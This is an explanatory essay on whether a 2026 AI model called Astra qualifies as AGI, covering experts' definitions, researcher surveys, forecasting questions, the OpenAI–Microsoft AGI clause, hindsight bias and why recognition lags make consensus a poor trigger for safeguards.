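Marcus thinks Astra falls short of conventional definitions of AGI, according to Expansión. He accepts that it has improved in some areas, such as programming, but sees no evidence of the same ability in all areas, and he doesn't think high benchmark scores can provide that evidence. In an October 2025 talk described by R&D World, he argued that language models often struggle with material unlike their training data, a weakness he says he wrote about in 1998. Astra's success in the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 is some evidence against the strongest version of this argument, though only for one kind of game.

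Marcus has also named a standard in advance. He and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and agreed to treat success on at least eight as strong evidence for the "general" in AGI.

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, seems to use a stricter standard. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes him as saying he would be "amazed if it really has matched all human cognitive capabilities". He added that he would eat his hat if people didn't find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but a few such failures would not rule out Competent AGI under Morris and colleagues' rule.

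Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, separates minimal AGI from full AGI. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* explains that a minimal AGI can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. A full AGI covers the entire range of human cognition, including achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies. To test for AGI, Legg would first check that a system passes all the typical tasks. Teams with full access to the system would then spend months looking for a weak point, and the system would qualify if they found none. A system therefore can't pass on the day it comes out, whatever its abilities, unless its developer gives such teams access months before release.

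In September, Legg said it was premature to declare that AGI had arrived. He remained comfortable with his forecast of a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. By late November he had reportedly raised his estimate for AGI by 2028 to 65%. Inc. Russia reports the change alongside a series of AI-assisted results in mathematics and physics, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The higher figure still leaves a 35% chance that AGI does not arrive by 2028, so Legg has not joined those who say it is here. The scientific results are also better evidence of exceptional ability than of minimal AGI.

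Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, defines AGI as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities and expects it in 2028 or 2029, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026). Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* lists problems he thought researchers still had to solve as of April 2026: models don't keep learning from experience, they lose track of information over long tasks, and they can make basic logical mistakes while solving difficult mathematics.

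Ben Goertzel, an early champion of the term AGI, has used Astra. He told Musser that it only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first remark does not place Astra below human level, since most definitions of AGI require a system only to match people. The lack of a creative spark might, if creativity is one of the required abilities. Joscha Bach, another AGI pioneer, objects that a truly intelligent system would not have to consume the entire internet or use so much computing power. His objection makes efficiency part of the definition, which someone who only needs the work done has little reason to accept.

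### Is the term too vague?

Information Age reports that Sam Altman recently called AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term". Yet Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) cites a *Time* article from about a week before Astra's launch in which he said that OpenAI was not quite at AGI, but would have an internal system he was willing to call AGI by the end of 2026. He must have some standard in mind to make that forecast.

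Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, questions OpenAI's description of AGI as "generally smarter than humans". She asks which humans it means, what AGI would be smarter at, and with which tools. She does not believe Astra has achieved AGI, because no definition or measurement is stable enough to support that judgement. But without a stable definition, nobody can show that Astra isn't AGI either, so her argument supports withholding judgement more than it supports answering no.

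### The AGI Society's comparison

On 10 September, the AGI Society, an association with its own research conference and journal, published an assessment of Huang's and Brockman's claims. It compared Astra's public results with a long list of tests that researchers had proposed. The tests included Turing's imitation game, the coffee test, in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar house, and Nilsson's employment test, in which a machine has to do the jobs people are paid to do. The assessment also covered standards for robots, self-driving cars and automated science.

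The assessment found evidence for several abilities that researchers had proposed as parts of general intelligence. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. It scored lower on AutomationBench, at 41.4%. Other abilities had not been tested directly in Astra. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, which asks whether a machine can create something its designers cannot explain, the assessment could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models.

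The AGI Society also distinguished between what each system had done. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had helped to formalise and verify it. People who credit a company's newest product with everything its models have achieved will overestimate the product.

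Using many tests prevents an assessor from picking one that gives a convenient answer, but the tests are not equally relevant. A language model without a body cannot make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, but few people would think worse of its legal or financial work for that reason. Even a complete set of results would not determine a level without a rule for combining them.

### Four definitions applied to Astra

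The table below applies four published definitions to Astra as OpenAI released it in September 2026, not to later versions such as GPT-6.2 Astra. "Untested" means that public results do not show whether Astra meets a criterion.

| Definition | Criterion | Astra | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Met | Judges usually took an older model, GPT-4.5, for a human |
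| Chen and colleagues | Expert performance in several domains | Met | Chen and colleagues' judgement of earlier models; Astra's mathematics results |
| OpenAI's charter | Highly autonomous | Unmet | In October, OpenAI's agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Untested | Existing tests cover too little of paid work |
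| ARC Prize | Learns as efficiently as people | Met | With the Provider Adapter, fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels |
| ARC Prize | Can acquire any skill that people can | Untested | The games cover few human skills |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing | Met | GPT-5 already had full marks in both |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Full marks in the other eight domains | Untested | GPT-5 fell short in all eight |

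Astra meets Chen and colleagues' definition of AGI, but nobody has shown that it meets the other three. Some of these judgments are open to argument. Goertzel, who thinks a creative spark is missing, might deny that Astra has the competent creative reasoning that Chen and colleagues' expert tier requires. OpenAI's charter doesn't say how much autonomy counts as high. The agents that OpenAI's researchers used in October were presumably at least as capable as Astra, yet they needed help with most half-day tasks, and a colleague who needed that much help would not normally count as highly autonomous. Someone who thinks mainly of shorter tasks could still count Astra as highly autonomous.

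The untested criteria are the broadest ones, such as "most economically valuable work" and "any skill". Testers have results for narrow abilities but very few for the general claim, so people rely on what they already expect. Someone impressed by the pace of progress will assume Astra would pass, while someone who shares Marcus's view of language models will assume it would fail.

Some of the untested criteria are probably unmet. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, one of the eight domains in the last row. While playing the ARC-AGI-3 games, Astra invented a shorthand for tracking positions and plans, but Huxiu points out that it discarded this shorthand after use and couldn't build on it in other tasks. A person who learned a game this way would usually remember something useful for the next one.

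### Surveys of researchers

In October 2026, the online publication Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers whether AGI exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the poll defined AGI as a system that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks, including tasks outside its original training, at least as well as a well-trained person. Of the respondents, 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, 19.4% expected it in three to five years, and 3.9% thought it impossible.

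With so few respondents, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points even for a random sample. Playtech describes them only as people who had published or contributed to papers on AI, including preprints. Of these, 43.7% were from Europe and 21.4% from North America. The poll is decent evidence that a minority of researchers think AGI exists, but it's a poor guide to the size of that minority.

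Some of the answers also conflict. If AGI exists, current methods were enough to build it, yet 23 people said that AGI exists and only 20 said that current methods are enough. At least three of the 23 must therefore have given a different answer to the question about methods. Of all respondents, 52.4% thought that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, the share rose to 69.6% for superintelligence, so at least some respondents distinguished it from AGI. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people no longer make this distinction.

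Larger surveys have asked different questions. AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its latest results in September 2026 from answers collected in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 authors from six leading venues, received answers from about 10% and analysed 1,580 of them. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because their employers now publish less at those venues.

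The respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they put the 50% date at 2098. Occupations are made up of tasks, so it is hard to see why automating all occupations should take 56 years longer. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. The two wordings may make respondents think of different things, such as a laboratory test and a world without jobs.

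Other surveys are older still. In one by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which had 475 participants according to The Decoder, more than three quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI (Fortune, 2025). University College London surveyed more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Tech Brew (2025) reported that 51% said AI research would inevitably lead to AGI and 24% disagreed. But the question about AGI had no timeline, so someone who expected AGI in 2200 could give the same answer as someone who thought it had already arrived.

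### What the disagreement is about

Much of the dispute comes from definitions. Agüera y Arcas and Bach could agree on what Astra can do and how much data it was trained on, and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because only Bach cares about the data. Similarly, Zvi remarks in *Quickly, There's No Time* that people who give timelines for AI are often talking about different milestones.

Experts also disagree about how much a system's weaknesses should count when it is strong elsewhere. In the spring of 2026, R&D World reported that Brockman expected AGI to be "still going to be jagged", but good enough at almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. Walsh gives far more weight to a failure that an eight-year-old would avoid. A shared definition would settle this only if it included a rule for combining performance on different tasks into an overall level.

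Experts also differ in how much they trust the evidence. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School who had early access to Astra, reported that it could work on a complex project by itself for days. Huxiu notes that nearly all of the favourable examples came from people with early access or a partnership with OpenAI. In one OpenAI demonstration, a footnote acknowledges that an operation shown in 15 seconds took 2 minutes and 54 seconds. The examples may still be accurate, but a sceptic can reasonably wait for independent tests. Those tests could change the sceptic's mind about what the system can do, but no test result can settle whether efficiency belongs in the definition of AGI.

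Experts may also disagree because they have different work in mind. Programmers and mathematicians see current models at their best. Rebecca Johnson objects that a definition based on economically valuable work leaves out care, ethical judgement and social knowledge. Even ordinary commerce can expose weaknesses that mathematics does not. Huxiu describes an AI system that ran a shop in San Francisco by itself, fell behind on the rent, approved time off indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in four months.

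Money is another reason for the disagreement. TechSpot (2026) remarks that Huang sounds as if he is trying to sell more Nvidia chips. Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt told Fortune in 2025 that AI companies had made big investments that "have to pay off". For years, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft would also have ended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's later technology if OpenAI's board declared AGI. According to Huxiu, the two companies replaced that condition with fixed dates in April 2026, so a declaration in September no longer had this consequence.

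But people with the same employer often disagree. At Google, Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI arrived years ago, while Legg and Hassabis think it is still to come. At OpenAI, Brockman, Altman and the chief research officer, Mark Chen, gave three different answers within ten days. Chen said the company had come 80% of the way to AGI. Commercial interest is a good reason to check a claim, but it doesn't predict well which side an expert will take.

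### Would one definition end the argument?

The Cybernews poll gives a rough idea of how much people disagree even when they are given the same definition of AGI. Two respondents chosen at random would have a 35% chance of disagreeing about whether AGI exists, compared with about 50% if the group had been evenly split. Respondents still had to decide for themselves what counts as a wide range of tasks and who counts as a well-trained person. A definition that named the tasks, the reference population and the pass mark would probably remove much of the remaining disagreement.

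A fixed definition of AGI would shift some of the disagreement to the definition itself. People could agree that Astra met it but still argue about whether the definition really described AGI, just as ARC Prize and OpenAI agree on Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores but not on what they mean.

Huxiu draws a stronger conclusion from the dispute. If a system had really crossed the threshold, it argues, the controversy should have disappeared, so the extent of the disagreement shows that AGI has not arrived. Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of new evidence on a probability, shows what this argument depends on:

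P(AGI | dispute) = P(AGI) × P(dispute | AGI) ÷ [P(AGI) × P(dispute | AGI) + P(not AGI) × P(dispute | not AGI)]

Suppose someone begins with a 50% chance that Astra is AGI, and is certain that experts would argue about it if it were not AGI. If they think there is a 10% chance that experts would argue about an actual AGI, the dispute should lower their estimate to about 9%, but if they think that chance is 80%, it should lower their estimate only to about 44%.

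A figure of 10% might be about right for a system that outperformed every human at everything, but 80% is more plausible for Competent AGI. Leading experts are usually well above the median in their own field, so they could honestly report that a system at the 50th percentile doesn't match them at the work they know best. Past milestones also suggest that disputes continue after a system succeeds. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* recalls that people long considered the Turing test nearly impossible to pass and a strong indicator of AGI. GPT-4.5's results on the test did not produce agreement that it was AGI.

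When well-informed people disagree about whether a system is AGI, their dispute is some evidence that the system is close to the levels they have in mind. If Astra were not AGI, experts might all agree that it wasn't, as they do about a pocket calculator. However, a good marketing campaign can also start a dispute.

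## When is a verdict in hindsight good enough?

How much the dispute over Astra matters depends on why someone wants to know whether it is AGI. A historian can wait decades for experts to agree. Someone who scores forecasts can also wait, provided the eventual answer is right. But a company whose payments depend on the answer gains or loses money for as long as the question stays open.

### Dating a recession

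Economists regularly settle this kind of question in hindsight. A committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private non-profit, decides when US recessions begin and end. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement December 1, 2008* (2008) put the latest peak in economic activity in December 2007, so the country had been in recession for about a year before the committee announced it.

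Delays of this length are normal. *Official BCDC Announcements*, by the Harvard economist Jeffrey Frankel, lists the committee's statements on four turning points between 2001 and 2010.

| Turning point | Date chosen | Announced | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recession begins | March 2001 | November 2001 | 8 months |
| Recession ends | November 2001 | July 2003 | 20 months |
| Recession begins | December 2007 | December 2008 | 12 months |
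| Recession ends | June 2009 | September 2010 | 15 months |

Part of the delay follows from the committee's definition of a recession as a significant decline in activity across the economy "lasting more than a few months". Even with perfect data, nobody could have known in January 2008 that the economy met this definition, because a bad month can be the start of a recession or a brief dip.

The rest of the delay comes from the data. The Congressional Research Service's *What is a Recession and Who Decided When It Started?* explains that statistics take time to compile. Government agencies also revise their first estimates. The committee regards payroll employment as the most reliable measure of employment, and The Harvard Crimson (2008) reported that payroll employment had peaked in December 2007 and fallen every month since. After so many months of decline, the recession's start date was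 hard to dispute. In April 2010 the committee announced that it was not yet ready to date the end of the recession, and in September it chose June 2009. Waiting made it less likely that the committee would have to withdraw a date.

The delay hardly matters to a historian, because the record dates the recession from when it began, not from when the committee announced it. It is a bigger problem for anyone who has to make a decision during the recession. Two thirds of the recession had passed by the time of the 2008 announcement, which James Poterba, NBER's president and a member of the committee, said "doesn't provide new information on where the economy is at this moment".

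A historian of AI would also benefit from waiting, since later tests and wider use might reveal what Astra could do. But economists have a committee that the Congressional Research Service calls the generally recognised arbiter of when recessions begin and end. The committee's definition of a recession is no more exact than many definitions of AGI, since it doesn't specify how large a "significant" decline is. So an accepted judge can partly make up for a vague definition.

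A similar committee for AGI would be hard to assemble. Many of the leading experts work for AI companies, own shares in them or have publicly committed themselves to an answer. Robert Hall, who chaired the NBER committee in 2010, was a Stanford professor with little to gain from dating the end of a recession to June rather than July.

Economists also have measurements that statisticians have collected in much the same way for decades. AI benchmarks rarely last that long, because testers replace them when models reach the top score or have been trained on the answers. Nobody has tested both GPT-3 and Astra on the same broad sample of paid work.

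The committee's measurements are also easier to combine than an AI model's scores. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement September 20, 2010* (2010) dated the quarterly low point to the second quarter of 2009, when the average of gross domestic product and gross domestic income was lowest. The value of what an economy produces is also the income from producing it, so the two should differ only by statistical error, which averaging reduces. A model's scores for mathematics and long-term memory measure different abilities, so their average depends on how much weight someone gives to each.

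However, a historian doesn't have to choose a date for AGI. The NBER published a spreadsheet of the data its committee considered, so anyone who disagreed could check it. Historians of AI could likewise record what each system did, under which conditions, and who called it AGI at the time, then leave readers to apply their own definitions.

### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters do need a verdict, because nobody can score a forecast without one. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability p that a forecaster gave and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

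Brier score = (p − o)²

Forecasts can be scored by the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower scores are better. Suppose one person gives a 90% chance that AGI will exist by 2030, and another gives 40%. If the answer is yes, they score 0.01 and 0.36. If it is no, they score 0.81 and 0.16. A late verdict only delays the scores, but a wrong verdict gives the better score to the person whose forecast was worse.

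Fixing the criteria in advance can reduce the room for error, as two well-known AGI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus do. Metaculus opened the weaker question in January 2020, and its *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* preserves that question's early wording. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, on the play-money prediction market Manifold, copies the stronger question's criteria.

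| Area | Weaker question | Stronger question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges ask difficult questions |
| Language and knowledge | 90% on a test of what ambiguous pronouns refer to | 90% on average, and at least 75% in every subject, on a large set of exam questions |
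| Mathematics and programming | 75th percentile of students on the SAT mathematics section, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | 90% on interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Games and robotics | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a complicated model car from written instructions |

A single, unified system has to meet all four criteria. For the weaker question, a public demonstration or a credible statement from the developer is enough. If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts he has chosen vote. The official date is when someone first described the system and its abilities in public, even if the vote comes later. Metaculus can therefore take its time, as the NBER committee does, without changing the date.

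A system could meet the weaker question's criteria without being what most people would consider AGI. None of the four tasks requires it to remember last week's conversation or finish a day of office work. Metaculus later changed the question's wording from "Artificial General Intelligence" to "weakly general AI". Some people worry that the stronger question's criteria are also too weak. Traders in the Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* put the chance of that at 76%, but there were only seven of them, and the market's creator will decide the answer.

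The criteria can also exclude a system that many people would call AGI. A model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more than ten SAT exams, and outsiders cannot check. According to Blockchain News, Ethan Mollick claimed in February 2026 that the 1984 Atari game was the only criterion of the weaker question that AI had yet to meet. A system could do an office job and still fail the criteria because nobody had tested it on that game.

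Criteria can also become outdated. The Loebner Prize, a contest based on the Turing test, last took place in 2019. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), a separate question from the one on AGI, records the result as "Ambiguous". The AGI question can still be resolved without the prize, since it asks only for a test of that type, but someone will have to judge what the prize would have required.

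Forecasts for the weaker question have moved later even as models have improved. In 2023, The Decoder reported a prediction of January 2026. A 2025 copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) gives a median of May 2027, and by July 2026 the median was August 2028, with October 2032 for the stronger question. It seems more likely that forecasters had noticed how much depends on whether anyone runs the remaining tests under the right conditions than that they had become more pessimistic about AI, but the medians alone can't show which explanation is correct.

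The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, asks when experts will agree. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record of prediction. In April and May 2026, it asked for the probability that more than half of the panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and when this would happen if it did. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two criteria:

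- It can outperform the 90th-percentile human professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, in all sectors, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The comparison is with human performance in 2025.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority would agree before 2100. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

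The expert date of 2050 assumes that a majority will form at some point. Multiplying the experts' probabilities by the 80% chance of that happening gives roughly a 40% chance of a majority by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate answers.

The definition is also very demanding. A system would fail to meet it if AI lagged behind in a single non-physical occupation, or if the developer decided not to sell the system. The comparison with 2025 prevents the standard from rising as professionals get better tools. But a footnote in the same report describes the standard as outperforming "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is harder than beating the 90th percentile.

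A panel can use its judgement where fixed criteria cannot. Its members could ignore a technicality such as the Atari game, or refuse to count a system that had exploited a loophole. The disadvantage is that forecasters have to predict the panel as well as the technology:

year of majority agreement = year the system arrives + recognition lag

If panellists take five years to recognise AGI, a forecast that they will agree in 2050 implies that the system arrives in 2045. The Forecasting Research Institute conflates the two dates when it summarises the result as a forecast that AGI "will occur by 2050".

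The lag could be long because a majority needs more than the panellists who are easiest to convince. If 49 of 100 panellists were convinced in 2035 and the next two only in 2045, the panel would reach a majority ten years after nearly half its members were convinced. If enough members reject the definition or distrust the tests, the panel might never reach a majority, however capable AI becomes. A majority could also form too early if an impressive product persuades panellists before anyone has tested it on the work of most occupations.

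The institute introduced LEAP as a three-year project, but the question runs until 2100. Unless someone keeps the panel going and replaces its members, nobody will hold the vote that would settle the forecasts.

Even specialists can misinterpret a forecast about agreement. The Forecasting Research Institute revised an earlier LEAP report after readers found that it had misinterpreted answers to such a question. Panellists had estimated what share of the panel would choose each of three scenarios as the best match for progress by 2030. Someone who expects 30% of panellists to choose rapid progress might be certain that most will choose something else, so the 30% isn't the chance they give to rapid progress.

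Combining criteria with agreement doesn't avoid these problems. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* required that Metaculus's weaker milestone had been reached "in retrospect" and that industry experts agreed. One trader bet against it because of the Atari game, and another commenter objected that industry experts are biased. Fixed criteria are usually better for comparing forecasters, because people can check the result without polling anyone. A consensus question is more useful to someone who wants to know when it will be widely accepted that AGI has arrived.

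### The OpenAI–Microsoft clause

Contracts are harder, because one party usually gains from an early verdict and the other from a late one. OpenAI and Microsoft had this problem for nearly seven years (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI planned to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs. Microsoft's rights did not extend to AGI, so someone would eventually have to decide which systems counted as AGI.

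At first, the six-member board of OpenAI's non-profit was to determine when the company had "attained AGI", as defined in its charter, VentureBeat reported in November 2023. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, found the arrangement unusual but saw no legal obstacle to it. The board's duty was to OpenAI's mission and not to investors, which was a reason to trust it. But three of its members were OpenAI executives, and Fortune (2024) pointed out that reaching AGI would change the terms of the deal with Microsoft to OpenAI's advantage. By the end of November 2023, the board had dismissed Altman, he had returned as chief executive, and five of the six members had left. When Microsoft agreed in 2019 to accept the board's judgement, it could not have known who would be on the board when the decision was made.

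Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, tried to have a court decide instead. According to Freethink's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and claims it has achieved AGI*, he sued in 2024 for a ruling that GPT-4 was AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. Morris and colleagues had placed that generation of chatbots at the Emerging level. Musk withdrew the lawsuit in June 2024, before the court ruled on the question.

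In December 2024, The Information reported that the two companies had agreed on a financial definition the year before. As Willison recounts, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. An accountant can check past profits, but judging whether a system could generate them requires predicting sales, costs and competition. A very capable system might never earn that much if rivals sold something similar for less.

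In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft (2025) published a joint statement changing the procedure. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Fortune (2025) relayed reports that Microsoft had worried about a premature declaration. The companies changed the terms again in April 2026, in a statement from OpenAI (2026) that did not mention AGI.

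| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Through 2032, including models after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
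| Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, as exclusive provider of OpenAI's models to developers | Until AGI | OpenAI can use any cloud provider |

The panel would have protected Microsoft against an unjustified declaration of AGI. But it would have considered the question only after OpenAI made a declaration, so it couldn't have corrected a late or missing one. OpenAI had a strong reason to declare early. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that Microsoft received roughly 20% of OpenAI's revenue. Transformer also noted that it was unclear how the panel would work or which definition it would use. In February 2026, a joint statement from OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the contractual definition and process were unchanged, but did not give the definition.

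Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella dismissed the idea of claiming an AGI milestone. The Decoder found it ironic that so much money depended on a term both chief executives had belittled. This is less odd given that they had inherited the term from a contract signed years earlier.

The April statement describes OpenAI's payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both conclude from this phrase that the AGI clause is dead. That inference is safe for the payments, since their end date is fixed and a verdict on AGI would not change them. It is less certain for Microsoft's rights to research methods, which the April statement doesn't cover.

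This history suggests that naming a new judge does little to settle a dispute over a level if the parties have no workable definition of it. The companies tried a board, a reported profit figure and an expert panel before they settled on dates and a cap, which anyone can check against a calendar and a set of accounts. This evidence is limited because the companies were also renegotiating cloud services and exclusivity, and they cited simplicity and "greater predictability" as their reasons rather than a disagreement over AGI. The vague clause may also have been useful in 2019, when it let them sign a contract without first agreeing on an event that seemed distant.

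A late verdict is good enough for a contract if the parties can reverse the effects of the delay. If a panel decided in 2029 that AGI had arrived in 2027, Microsoft could repay two years of revenue, provided the contract allowed it. Access to research methods could not be reversed, because Microsoft's engineers would still know what they had read.

### What hindsight distorts

Waiting gives people more evidence, but knowing what happened also changes how they judge the evidence they already had. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this effect, now called hindsight bias, in experiments published in 1975. Participants read about an unfamiliar event, such as an 1814 conflict between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. Fischhoff told each of four groups that a different outcome had occurred, and told a fifth group nothing about how the event ended. He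 asked everyone how likely each outcome had been, given the description.

People who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a probability of about 34% on average, while those told the British had won gave it about 57%. For a Gurkha victory, the figures were about 21% and 38%. The groups read the same description, so the difference came from what Fischhoff told them about the ending. Being told an ending also changed which facts in the description they considered relevant.

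In two further experiments, Fischhoff told people an outcome and asked them to answer as if they didn't know it, or as others who didn't know it would. They still overestimated its probability. In another study that year, he and Ruth Beyth asked students to recall predictions they had made before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. When students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they actually had.

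If most people in 2035 agree that AGI arrived with Astra, they may remember the evidence of 2026 as clearer than it was, and think Marcus and Legg unreasonable for doubting it. If progress stalls instead, Astra's weaknesses may seem to have been decisive all along. Fischhoff's participants judged events with definite outcomes, whereas a later consensus on AGI would be a judgement, so the size of the hindsight bias could differ. Dated forecasts that include their reasons are a partial remedy. They prevent people from later changing their account of what they expected, though they can't guarantee a fair verdict.

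Historians may also no longer be able to test the systems they want to judge. OpenAI shut down its original GPT-3 models in January 2024, including the version whose arithmetic Kojima and colleagues had improved by asking it to think step by step. Outside researchers can no longer repeat that experiment, look for a better prompt, or test Sloan's claim that GPT-3 was AGI by running today's benchmarks on the model. They have to rely on old scores from tests that used the prompts and tools of the time. Those scores probably understate what GPT-3 could do, so historians who use them may date AGI too late.

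This loss is avoidable. Anyone who downloaded Llama 2 can still run it. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Historians can use preserved weights only if the company gives them access, and they would also need the harness. A researcher with only the Standard harness could badly underestimate how well Astra once played the ARC-AGI-3 games.

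## Why does a verdict in hindsight fail as a basis for precaution?

A late verdict can still settle a forecast, and the parties to a contract can sometimes repay what the delay cost. A safeguard doesn't work backwards in this way, because its purpose is to prevent harm that has not yet happened. A precautionary trigger that waits until people agree that a system is AGI therefore has a timing problem:

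1. A safeguard has to be in place before the harm occurs.
2. People tend to agree that a system has reached a general level only after broad use, which covers tasks that tests leave out.
3. Broad use exposes people to whatever harm the system can cause.
4. A trigger that waits for agreement therefore adds safeguards only after the exposure has begun.

Exposure to a danger is not the same as harm, so whether the trigger is too late depends on how quickly the harm arrives. Suppose that people agree L months after release, that a developer then needs s months to put safeguards in place, and that the harm comes h months after release. The safeguards are in time only if

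L + s < h

If agreement on a capability level takes 12 months and putting safeguards in place takes another three, the safeguards can prevent a harm that needs two years to develop but not one that occurs after six months. If a harm could happen at any time and the risk is 1% a month, there is an 11% chance that it occurs before the verdict at 12 months. At 5% a month, the chance is 46%.

The second step is the easiest to dispute because it describes only a tendency. If experts settled the tasks, the reference population and the pass mark in advance, they might agree on a system's level before anyone outside the developer had used it, but they have not done so yet. Morris and colleagues do not require a system to be deployed before it can count as AGI, partly for safety, since such a rule would mean releasing a system to find out what it is.

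### Twelve months of progress

Assume a recognition lag of 12 months, which is how long the NBER committee took to announce the recession that began in December 2007. Assume also that the developer releases the system as soon as it reaches the level, and that the length of the tasks that frontier models can manage doubles every four months. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute both published estimates close to this in 2026. During the lag, the task length grows by a factor of

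2^(12 ÷ 4) = 8

If the system could manage ten-hour tasks on release, the newest models would manage 80-hour tasks by the time people agreed on its capability level. At the average rate Epoch AI found, the lead would also have changed hands about seven times. The verdict would be correct, but it would describe a system that was no longer at the frontier.

Open models, whose weights anyone can download, make the delay harder to make up for. If they trail the frontier by about four months, as Epoch AI has estimated, they match the system eight months before the verdict. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, notes that developers cannot recall such weights after release. Users can also remove the safeguards more easily and run the model where nobody monitors it. A government that acted on the verdict could still regulate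 the original product, but it couldn't retrieve downloaded copies of the open models that match it.

Both results depend on the assumed rates. Bengio and colleagues report that the length of coding tasks AI agents can reliably complete grew from under 10 minutes to about half an hour in a year, which is roughly a tripling, or a doubling every seven to eight months. The table compares this slower rate with the four-month doubling for different lags.

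| Recognition lag | Growth at a four-month doubling | Growth at a tripling each year | How long open models have matched the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 1.3 times | not yet |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.7 times | 2 months |
| 12 months | 8 times | 3 times | 8 months |
| 24 months | 64 times | 9 times | 20 months |

The growth figures come mainly from software tasks, and an eightfold increase in task length does not mean eight times the danger. The ability to do longer tasks might not make a model any more helpful with a weapon, while a small improvement could supply the one step an attacker lacked. How far open models lag is also uncertain. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in AI Snake Oil that Chinese companies, which publish many of the leading open models, were at most six to 12 months behind American ones. If the gap were 12 months, open models would catch up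 only as the verdict arrived. The average lag may also be wrong for a particular dangerous ability, especially if developers of open models remove that ability or decide not to publish the model.

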